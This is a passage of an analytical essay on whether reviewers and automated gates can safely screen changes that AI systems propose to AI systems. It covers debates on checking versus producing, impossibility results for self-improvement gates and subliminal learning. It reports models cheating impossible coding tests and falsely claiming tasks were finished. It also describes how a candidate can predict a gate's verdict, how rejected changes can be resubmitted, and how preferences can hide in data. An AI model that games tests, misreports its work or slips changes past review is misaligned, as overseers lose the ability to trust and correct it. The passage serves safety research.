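Another commenter pointed out that developers can keep fixing the faults an AI assistant reports without ever establishing that no serious fault remains, which they need to know before adopting the code. Each round of reporting and fixing may make it more likely that none remains, and if an able assistant searches for a long time and finds nothing, that is some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the assistant would have found the kind of fault the code might contain.

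### Most good-looking proposals may be bad

Wentworth also argues by counting. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, and some of those would actually be good. But being good is an additional and complicated requirement, and he expects any such requirement to cut the number of documents exponentially, so nearly all the proposals that look good would be bad.

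Another participant in the same discussion illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ documents would still look promising after a leading researcher had studied them for a month, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising documents would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. If five years of study reduced the promising documents to 2¹⁵⁰, the odds would improve to one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. On these numbers, developers cannot solve the problem by reviewing for longer, and they need a system that already selects documents for being correct as well as for looking promising.

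Christiano objected that the count applies equally to human authors. It would imply that almost everything people write that looks like good alignment work is wrong, which he considered only partly true. It would also mean that a reviewer's skill hardly matters until she is nearly perfect, which he thought was obviously mistaken. He preferred to ask what would happen if people delegated the research to sociopaths. Wentworth answered that human authors have access to their own thinking and can trust the process that led them to an idea, whereas an AI could produce a convincing line of reasoning that it never followed.

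Christiano seems right that the counting argument proves too much. Nobody picks at random among all promising documents, and a language model that has learned from human research starts out much closer to human reasoning than a random choice would be. The argument has force only to the extent that training rewards appearance alone.

### Easier is not the same as easy

Wentworth and Christiano have also argued about air conditioners. Someone who buys a portable unit with a single hose can stand in front of it and feel cold air, but may not notice that the unit also pushes air out through the hose, which draws warm air into the house from outside.

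In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth generalises from such cases. He predicts that if he researched any one of the objects in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or water bottle, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be in some way he had not noticed. For example, an awkwardly placed screen makes his neck sore hours later, and it takes him some effort to work out why. Since buyers do not see such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI to go wrong in the same way. He thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is right on this point, but a significant chance that AI will do most alignment research successfully.

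Several readers objected that his examples show only that checking is not easy, while the claim he set out to refute is that checking is easier than producing. A person who cannot make a pepper grinder can still tell whether one grinds pepper. A chair may have faults that take years to appear, but finding some of them is still far easier than building a better chair from scratch.

The distinction is sound, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to use AI for research. For screening, though, whether reviewers catch the faults that would make a change unsafe matters more than whether checking is easier than producing. Suppose that checking a grading rule takes a tenth of the work of inventing it, but reviewers still miss one unsafe rule in five. Christiano would be right that checking takes less effort, and Wentworth would still be right about the danger. Wentworth makes a similar point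 in his reply to the objection. His argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to check, only one that people's survival depends on.

Cryptography suggests how much work good checking can take. In the discussion of Leike's plan, one participant was sure that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and thought that many of the field's past mistakes involved fairly obvious gaps that researchers would have looked into if they had had cheap AI labour. Another pointed to AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that most experts consider secure but nobody has proved secure. This participant guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what attacks a cipher must withstand. Both could be right, because judging a new proposal may be quick once people have learned how to judge work in its field. Alignment research is young,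 and nobody has yet built up that knowledge.

### A client who does not know what to ask for

Reviewers miss some faults because they do not know what they need. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) compares developers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert in the sketch is honest and competent, but a client this confused would be just as likely to hire someone who simply draws something she likes, and she would not know that anything had gone wrong.

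He gives an AI example that he admits is cruder than the failures he expects. A developer asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the plan it has just proposed. A colleague with tools for looking inside the model reports that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their manager concludes that the model is not trying to deceive them, so they can trust the answer. Nobody has noticed that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Small reversible steps don't help here, because people undo a step only when they see that it failed.

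Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that people often delegate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. No single person could design an iPhone or an airliner. Wentworth answered that good products usually come from companies whose leaders could have done any one piece of the work, and that when the leaders couldn't have, the products are worse than buyers realise. His uncle, who runs a septic tank business, once paid for a simple customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess. Another commenter pointed out that people don't need to be programmers to notice that an app is slow and full of bugs.

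A commenter called DirectedEvolution stated this as a general condition. People can buy what they do not understand if they can recognise success and credibly promise a reward for it, and if somebody is able to do the job. President Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but he could see whether the astronauts landed and came home. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 were hard to invent, but researchers could test them in ordinary clinical trials. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox, had plenty of money to offer for a vaccine, but doctors in his day had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

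This seems to be the best answer to Wentworth, and it also shows where his argument holds. The company knows how to recognise a better matrix routine, so it can accept one from an AI it does not understand. With the grading rule, its position is closer to that of Louis XV. It could reward answers with more citations, but it has no established test for the behaviour it wants, which includes how the model acts when nobody is grading it. Wentworth wants developers to learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even partial understanding helps, since a manager who had thought about more ways for a plan to fail would be more likely to question the conclusion about the language model.

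### Errors that nobody intends

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that screening can fail even when the AI is not trying to defeat it with hidden code or secret bargains. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents helps to collect the evidence that the next generation is safe. They assume that the first agents are not scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These agents could still misbehave in isolated ways, such as by reward hacking.

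The problem starts with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. A task can lack a clear test and still be easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they rarely get it wrong. It is much harder to decide what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one, and experts may all err in the same direction.

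Suppose that reviewers are too easily impressed when a model never lies in an honesty test, and seldom ask whether the test's questions resembled real use. If developers train agents on these reviewers' ratings, the agents learn to produce such tests. The agents are not trying to mislead anyone and may not know that the tests are poor. The reviewers then approve the tests because their judgment has the same flaw as the ratings used in training. The 2025 post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* calls a similar worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" and traces it to Yudkowsky and Wentworth.

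Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect an AI's errors to be harder to find.

Training a model on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Human authors also write to please reviewers, because their careers depend on it, but the pressure on them is weaker. A scientist receives a few dozen reviews in a career, whereas training can adjust a model after many thousands of judgements.

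AI agents also make mistakes that people would not make and therefore do not look for. An agent writing a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This error is easy to fix once someone has seen it, and reviewers can add it to a checklist. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a test's purpose could leak in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

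People may be unable to judge some arguments. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might rest on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns an AI has learned from huge amounts of data. The strict reviewer would reject such a method, which protects the developers if the argument for it is bad, but if the argument is good, they lose a method that works, possibly the only one. Carlsmith hopes that research can first be automated at the level of human experts, which would postpone this problem and perhaps produce better ways of dealing with it.

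The remaining reason is that AI agents are likely to make the same errors. If one agent overlooks a flaw, a second agent with the same weights will probably overlook it too. This weakens Drexler's suggestion of asking competing systems to criticise one another. Developers could avoid identical weights by using models from different companies, but those models learn from much of the same text and are often trained in similar ways.

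Current models already make false claims of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from the developers' own documents on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. On such tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries by default to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely states that it has finished the task. These figures are evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading work, but they do not show that such work deceives reviewers. Any claim of success on an impossible task is plainly false, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

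Science usually survives bad judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the ether carried light, and the belief did little damage before the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. But developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may discover the error only after they have put it to use. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. In capabilities research, developers have hard measures such as revenue and can always recover from a failure and try again, while in alignment they depend on fallible human judgement. Leike and Christiano would reply that failures come first in weaker systems, and that developers learn a good deal from them. Bowkis and colleagues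 agree that developers can test their methods on weaker systems, but doubt that the methods will keep working on AI more capable than people.

### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Developers can draw a badly wrong overall conclusion even from results that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten may rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so an error in that theory would undermine them all. Developers who overlook this and treat the papers as independent would be too confident that scheming is very unlikely.

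Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that the developers begin with even odds that the next model is scheming, and that each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce them to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that, after reading all ten, the developers still see one chance in five that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers tell them nothing. The probability of scheming is then

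0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%.

That is about a hundred times higher, although no paper contains a mistake and each may have stated openly that it relied on the theory. The error comes from adding the papers together, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will not find it.

If a company uses one set of tests to decide whether to accept each of 1,000 proposed changes, and the tests include no questions about the model's own faults, they will not catch changes that make the model less honest about those faults. Every approval relies on tests that omit the same questions, so the hundreds of approvals are not independent judgements.

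Developers can allow for a shared assumption if they know about it. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that some engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Dependencies that nobody has identified, or that appear suddenly, are harder to handle. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every earlier result that assumed this was impossible would lose its value at once. Developers could ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers, which would leave less evidence to combine, but they would then be trusting the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

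Scalable oversight does not yet solve this either. Most of its methods split a hard question into easier ones for people to judge. In *debate*, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person can settle it by judging a single step. That works when the claim follows from its steps, as in a proof. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and existing methods have no satisfactory rule for combining them. Some of the smaller questions are also matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

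The other approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they cannot. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. To find out whether this had worked, they would have to judge the new test, which is the kind of task they could not supervise in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that only experts can settle, so that researchers can check non-experts' verdicts against the right answers. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them.

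## What theory says about checking improvements

Leike and Wentworth both used examples from computer science when they disagreed about whether checking work is easier than producing it. Computer scientists have proved results on this, but only for precisely defined problems. A reviewer can state only some of her questions about a proposed change that precisely.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

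Suppose someone wants to know whether any of the numbers 3, 14, 27, 38, 46, 61 and 85 add up to exactly 121. There are 127 ways to choose one or more of the seven, and without a better method they would have to try them one by one. But if they are told "14, 46 and 61", they can confirm the answer with two additions. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, and confirming one still takes at most 59 additions.

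This puzzle belongs to the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, supporting information that a computer can check quickly. ("Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.) Here the certificate is the selection itself. Computer scientists conjecture that some problems in NP cannot be solved comparably quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open problem, so nobody has proved that solving is harder than checking, even for large sudokus.

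The definition of NP requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". No known kind of short certificate can always prove that no selection adds up to a target such as 121. Code review has a similar asymmetry. A single pair of matrices that the matrix routine multiplies incorrectly is a certificate that it has a bug, but no single pair can confirm that it has no bugs, because that claim covers every pair.

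Safety is harder to check than correctness. A computer can check whether a selection of numbers adds up to 121 because arithmetic defines that condition. "Unsafe" depends on what the developers would reject, and nobody has turned that into a condition a program can test. For the grading rule, the reviewer could write a narrower condition, such as "the trained model never cites a source that does not exist". A program could check any one answer against a library catalogue, but the condition covers only one kind of bad behaviour, and it is a claim about every answer the model will ever give.

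### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that even an exact definition of a behaviour does not make a fully general checker possible. His theorem is about what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

The reason comes from Wentworth's example of programs that eventually stop. Suppose a company wants a tool that determines whether a program will ever delete its own activity log. For any program, someone could write a larger one that runs the original in a sealed simulation and deletes its own log if and only if the original stops. A perfect log checker would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

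Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular one. For example, it is easy to verify that a program that only prints "hello" does not delete a log. The theorem is also compatible with the strict reviewer's policy, but it does not determine how many harmless programs she will reject.

Rice's theorem also applies less directly to a neural network than to ordinary code. A model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 and produces one more does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so its developers could in principle test every input. In practice there are too many inputs to test, about 10⁴⁷⁰, but that limit doesn't come from Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again when the model acts as an agent that writes and runs programs.

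### A machine that demands proof

A proof is a certificate that protects the reader even from a dishonest author, since a faulty step is faulty whoever wrote it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system around this idea. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs.
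2. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite of the machine's software and an attempted proof about it.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current software. Utility is a formal measure of what the machine is supposed to achieve.
4. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

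A rewrite passes only if it is proven better than keeping the current software, which includes the option of continuing to search for a better one. Expected utility also covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof must account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible. A reviewer who approves changes one at a time has no comparable assurance.

Checking the proofs is simple because the searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, which rules out invalid steps. But the machine must pass over every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, because he thought people could not do much with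 an unprovable improvement either. This seems wrong. AI developers adopt a training method because it did well in trials, and hardly ever because somebody proved a theorem about it. Schmidhuber is more persuasive when he argues that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

To run the company's language model as a Gödel machine, somebody would have to write down as axioms:

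- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory
- the starting software, including every weight in the network and the procedure that trains it
- how the outside world responds to the model's output, which includes what users ask next and what they do with the answers
- what each outcome is worth and what each computation costs

A description of the hardware and software would be very long, but it could be written precisely. The outside world is harder to describe. Schmidhuber allows loose assumptions about it, for example that the environment follows some unknown but computable probability distribution. Loose assumptions are more likely to be true, but less can be proved from them. For the grading rule, the searcher would need to prove that thousands of rounds of training toward the new scores produce a network with higher expected utility. No one has proved anything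 comparable about a large language model. A faster subroutine is a much better candidate for proof. Schmidhuber notes that it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the trouble, without calculating the exact benefit.

The worst problem is the utility function, which would have to express what the company ought to want from an answer. If it is wrong, the machine will prove that changes are beneficial by the wrong measure. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and its proof that it should do so would be valid.

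### A candidate that consults the gate

Most automated gates rely on tests or on another model's verdict and do not require proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) work out what such a gate could guarantee. They released the paper as a preprint, before peer review, but also provide a computer-checkable version of the main proofs.

Moser and colleagues treat an AI agent as a program with a *true score*, which measures how good its behaviour is and may be impossible to compute. A gate is a procedure that compares the current program with a candidate, then always stops and either accepts or rejects the candidate. It is *sound* if every candidate it accepts raises the true score, and *complete* if it accepts every candidate that does. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

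The proof needs only a simple score. A program gets one point if it prints 1 on the input 0, and no points otherwise. The current program prints 0, so it has no points. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts, it has let through a program with no points, which is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the candidate scores one point, so the gate has turned down an improvement. The candidate has to contain a description of itself, and a theorem Stephen Kleene proved decades earlier guarantees that such a program exists.

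For a gate that judges one candidate at a time, this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, and they use the same construction to rule out some workarounds. The result still holds if the gate only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one, because the program that generates the list can use the same construction. Randomizing the gate does not help either. If a random gate erred at most a third of the time on every candidate, a deterministic gate could run through all the sequences of coin flips, follow the majority, and never err. Keeping the gate secret stops a proposer from building such a candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the next one.

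The result still leaves room for screening, because it rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The strict reviewer does not need completeness. The theorem guarantees that she will lose some good changes, but the share could be one in a million or nearly all. A gate that demands proofs misses infinitely many improvements and may still accept infinitely many. The theorem also concerns improvement rather than safety, and a change that improves nothing may do no harm.

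Finally, the theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't the kind of procedure it covers. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop, but it isn't evidence that people do better. Their candidate works because it can determine the gate's decision in advance, and a model trained on reviewers' approval has had a lot of practice predicting reviewers' decisions.

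### What a time limit restores

An automated gate can regain both guarantees in a weaker form by setting limits. Suppose it considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a *bounded score*, which is what the candidate achieves within a million steps. The gate can compute this score for every candidate by running it, so it can always find an improvement in the bounded score if the list contains one. The trap fails because the candidate would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate runs other programs for up to a million steps each, so the candidate cannot finish in time and scores nothing.

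The guarantees now apply only to the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score but lower the true score. In a version with ten tasks, the original program answers all ten correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough at one task but wrong at another.

| Updates so far | Right and quick | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
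|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate cannot distinguish a correct answer that exceeds the time limit from a wrong one, since both score zero. It therefore records five improvements in a row while the program loses half of its ability. This happens without any attempt at deception, and every verdict is correct by the gate's own measure.

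Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. It is not known how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer checks. If the updates made the model worse at something outside the ten tasks, such as admitting its own mistakes, even a much longer test would not detect it.

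### A thousand proposals

None of these theorems gives an error rate, and a company may be content with a check that is very good but imperfect. How good it has to be depends on how many changes go through it.

Let each of 1,000 proposals have a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, and let reviewers miss one unsafe change in ten. The chance that a given proposal is unsafe and gets through is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance of at least one false acceptance in the whole series is

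1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To hold this to 5 per cent, the reviewers could miss no more than about one unsafe change in 200. With 10,000 proposals, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

Reviewers could miss fewer unsafe changes by becoming stricter, but they would also reject more safe ones. In a rough model, reviewers rate how safe each change seems overall and accept every change rated above a cut-off. The ratings of safe and unsafe changes follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Suppose the reviewers miss 10 per cent of unsafe changes and reject 10 per cent of safe ones. If they reduce their miss rate to 0.5 per cent only by raising the cut-off, they will reject about half of the safe changes.

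The AI may also resubmit a rejected change. If it submits the same unsafe change in ten different forms, and reviewers have an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The AI may do this without any intent to deceive reviewers, because the change does well on whatever measure it is trying to raise.

Developers can greatly reduce this risk by halting to investigate the first time they catch an unsafe change. The chance that another gets through before that first catch is about 10 per cent, both for the ten resubmissions and for the series of 1,000. But they would halt after about 110 proposals on average, which a company in a hurry would find hard to accept. They would also have to recognise the change as unsafe, because a reviewer who rejects it as merely unclear has no reason to raise an alarm.

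These figures change if the errors are not independent. A reviewer who misses a fault because she has never heard of it will probably miss it in all ten forms. In the extreme case, the ten forms pass or fail together, so resubmitting the change leaves its chance of acceptance at 10 per cent. Correlation also lowers the chance of at least one false acceptance in the longer series, but the average number stays at one. If all the unsafe proposals shared a single fault, there would be roughly a 90 per cent chance that none got through and a 10 per cent chance that all ten or so did.

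Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same unsafe changes. If two reviewers each miss one unsafe change in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. The chance of at least one false acceptance in 1,000 proposals then falls from 63 per cent to about 10, and a third reviewer would bring it to about 1 per cent. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that no reviewer would see, 5 per cent of unsafe changes always get through, and the chance of at least one false acceptance stays above 39 per cent however many reviewers the company hires. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about AI agents that make the same mistakes applies equally to human reviewers.

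Rollback works much like a later round of review. If developers notice and reverse nine in ten of the unsafe changes they have accepted, before these do serious harm, the chance that a harmful one remains is again about 10 per cent. To lower that chance to 5 per cent, they would have to reverse about 95 per cent. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built learning systems that used rollback in place of proof. These systems periodically undid any changes to themselves that had not led to faster gains in reward. This removes changes that reduce the reward, but not those that raise it for the wrong reasons. For the same reason, a company's rollback is only as effective as an independent reviewer if the monitoring can reveal faults that the reviewers missed.

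### Improvement without end

Recursive self-improvement might not stop after 1,000 proposals. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint from March, asks whether a gate could let a system improve for ever while keeping the total risk finite. Let *δₙ* be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and *TPRₙ* (for "true positive rate") the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

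*δ₁* + *δ₂* + *δ₃* + … is finite, and

*TPR₁* + *TPR₂* + *TPR₃* + … is infinite.

The finite sum is meant to limit risk, and the infinite sum is meant to let improvements continue. A gate that keeps missing one unsafe change in ten violates the finite-sum condition, because 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + … grows without limit. A gate whose miss rate falls as 1/*n*² satisfies it, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

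When safe and unsafe changes overlap in what the gate can observe, a gate that misses fewer unsafe changes also accepts fewer safe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality, *TPRₙ* ≤ *C* × *δₙ*^*β*, where *TPRₙ* is the acceptance rate for safe changes, *δₙ* is the miss rate for unsafe ones, and *C* and *β* are constants that depend on the overlap, with *β* less than 1. If *β* is 0.75 and the miss rate falls as 1/*n*², the acceptance rate for safe changes is at most *C*/*n*^1.5. Those terms also have a finite sum, so improvement eventually stops.

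This holds when the miss rate falls at least as fast as 1/*nᵖ* for some *p* greater than 1. Scrivens concedes that if it falls a little more slowly, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the best possible gate may meet both conditions. In such cases, a limit still applies to what a gate can achieve over a finite number of proposals. If the bell curves are one standard deviation apart and the miss rates add up to 1, the acceptance rates for safe changes add up to at most about 18 over 1,000 proposals and 87 over a million.

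These ceilings look severe mainly because of how the paper defines the rates. It calculates each rate over only the safe changes or only the unsafe ones, so neither rate depends on how many proposals are unsafe. In the series of 1,000 proposals above, the miss rates add up to 100, but the expected number of false acceptances is one, because only 1 per cent of the proposals are unsafe. With the same bell curves, a developer willing to tolerate that one expected false acceptance could adopt about 385 of the 990 safe changes.

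A finite sum of miss rates is therefore enough to limit the risk, but it isn't necessary. Only the sum of the miss rates, each multiplied by the chance that the proposal is unsafe, has to be finite. If that chance fell as 1/*n*², a gate that always missed one unsafe change in ten would make about 0.16 false acceptances in total, on average, and could keep accepting most safe changes. Developers of a black-box AI have no guarantee that the share of unsafe proposals will fall, and it might rise as the system changes. The two conditions don't account for this share, which depends on the proposer.

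For the main theorem, Scrivens also assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe changes stays the same and that each change is a continuous adjustment to a system's weights. The second assumption fits the effect of the 50,000 training examples on the network better than it fits a rewritten matrix routine.

The proposed solution is to verify changes instead of classifying them as safe or unsafe. It requires a system known to be safe by some margin *m*, and a number *L* that limits how far the system's behaviour can move per unit of change in its weights. Any change smaller than *m*/*L* moves the behaviour by less than the margin, so the gate can accept it without a trial.

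The companion preprint *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests both approaches on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. None of the 18 classifying gates met both conditions. One had miss rates that added up to about 184 over 500 rounds. Another, retrained every 50 rounds, accepted nothing after round 42. Even a classifier network that labeled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly kept accepting unsafe changes. The verifying gate accepted all 500 changes, and all of them were safe.

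The comparison is too favourable to the verifying gate. Scrivens tested the classifying gates on random adjustments to every weight, only about 19 per cent of which were safe, but tested the verifying gate on adjustments about 30 times smaller. A typical adjustment of the larger size is about 20 times too big for the verifying gate to accept, so it would have rejected almost all of them. Many small changes that pass the gate can add up to a larger one, but somebody has to measure the margin and *L* again along the way.

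The verifying gate accepts some changes and rejects others, just as a classifier does, so the impossibility theorem would apply to it too if the theorem's assumption of overlap held. The assumption fails because every change below the size limit is safe, so there is no overlap there. The theorem therefore separates gates that can identify a set of changes containing only safe ones from gates that can't, rather than separating verifying from classifying.

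A larger-scale test of the method shows how much depends on the definition of "safe". Scrivens tried it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its earlier value. All 50 changes within the method's size limit met this standard, but so did 92 of 100 larger ones. *L* was an estimate with a safety factor, not a proven bound. A change could teach a model to invent citations without making it noticeably worse at predicting text, and this gate would accept that change.

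The overlap assumption is the part of the theory most relevant to the reviewer. There would be no overlap if she could see everything that determines whether a change is safe, because no safe change would then look the same to her as an unsafe one. For the matrix routine, the code and the machine it runs on determine what it will compute. For the grading rule, she can read only its ten lines, and their effect depends on the network being trained. The same lines might make one network more careful and teach another to invent its sources.

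## Whether a proposed change shows what it will do to the model

Most proposed changes have effects that are harder to predict from reading than the matrix routine's, but easier than the grading rule's. Developers already let AI systems suggest code, training data, tools and instructions for themselves, and researchers have measured what some of those changes did. Their results help to show how much a careful reader could have predicted before anyone ran the changed system.

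### Code that must give the same answer

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to improve programs. The models suggest edits, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and the better versions become starting points for more edits. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important matrix routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

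AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for dividing the matrices into smaller tiles. A chip multiplies large matrices by multiplying these tiles and adding up the results. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, but every size gives the same mathematical answer, so a bad rule would only slow the multiplication. The system's white paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, explains that engineers collected matrix shapes from the routine's users, let the system search for a rule on half of them, and tested the rule on the other half.

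A reader can predict almost completely how this change will affect the trained model, because it should have hardly any effect. The exception is rounding, because computers round as they add and a different tile size can change the order of the additions, so the last digits of a product may differ.

Google also uses a formula from AlphaEvolve to assign computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

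−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and a higher score gives it higher priority. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use both resources evenly. A job that needs half of each scores −3. One that needs 90 per cent of the free processor capacity and 10 per cent of the free memory scores about −10. The formula cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable.

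Nobody could have told from the formula that it would recover 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, because the gain depends on the jobs people submit. Engineers estimated the gain with a simulator, tested the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and confirmed the result after deployment. They chose the formula over a neural network trained for the same task, partly because people can read and debug the formula and predict what it will do.

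AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for a model's attention routine, a central part of most language models. This code is harder to review because it isn't meant for people to edit. The team compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare failures, so human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32 per cent faster, was correct for all possible inputs.

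A reviewer can check a design without finding it intuitive. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit from the system as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Yudkowsky's argument about plans that people cannot follow is weak here because an arithmetic circuit has a specified output for every input. Engineers can verify those outputs without knowing how anyone would have thought of the circuit.

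But an evaluator checks only what someone thought to include. Users of AlphaEvolve typically supply the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes many months of work to discover the hidden constraints that would guide it to valid solutions. For a matrix routine, one unstated constraint might be that the code must not copy the model's weights to another computer. A test of speed and accuracy would not reveal a breach, but an engineer could look for one by reading a few hundred lines of code, or run the routine on a machine with no outside connection.

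Google Research's *AI as a research partner* holds mathematical discoveries by AI to the standard that either a computer can confirm a proof or an expert certifies the result. The tile rule comes close to meeting this standard, but few changes that alter what a model learns could do so.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. It works as follows:

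1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love wolves, say, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

One experiment used a version of Alibaba's Qwen model and trained the student on 10,000 lists. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Training raised this to 50.4 per cent in the best setting with Qwen's default instructions. Preferences for cats and eagles also transferred, but a preference for dolphins did not.

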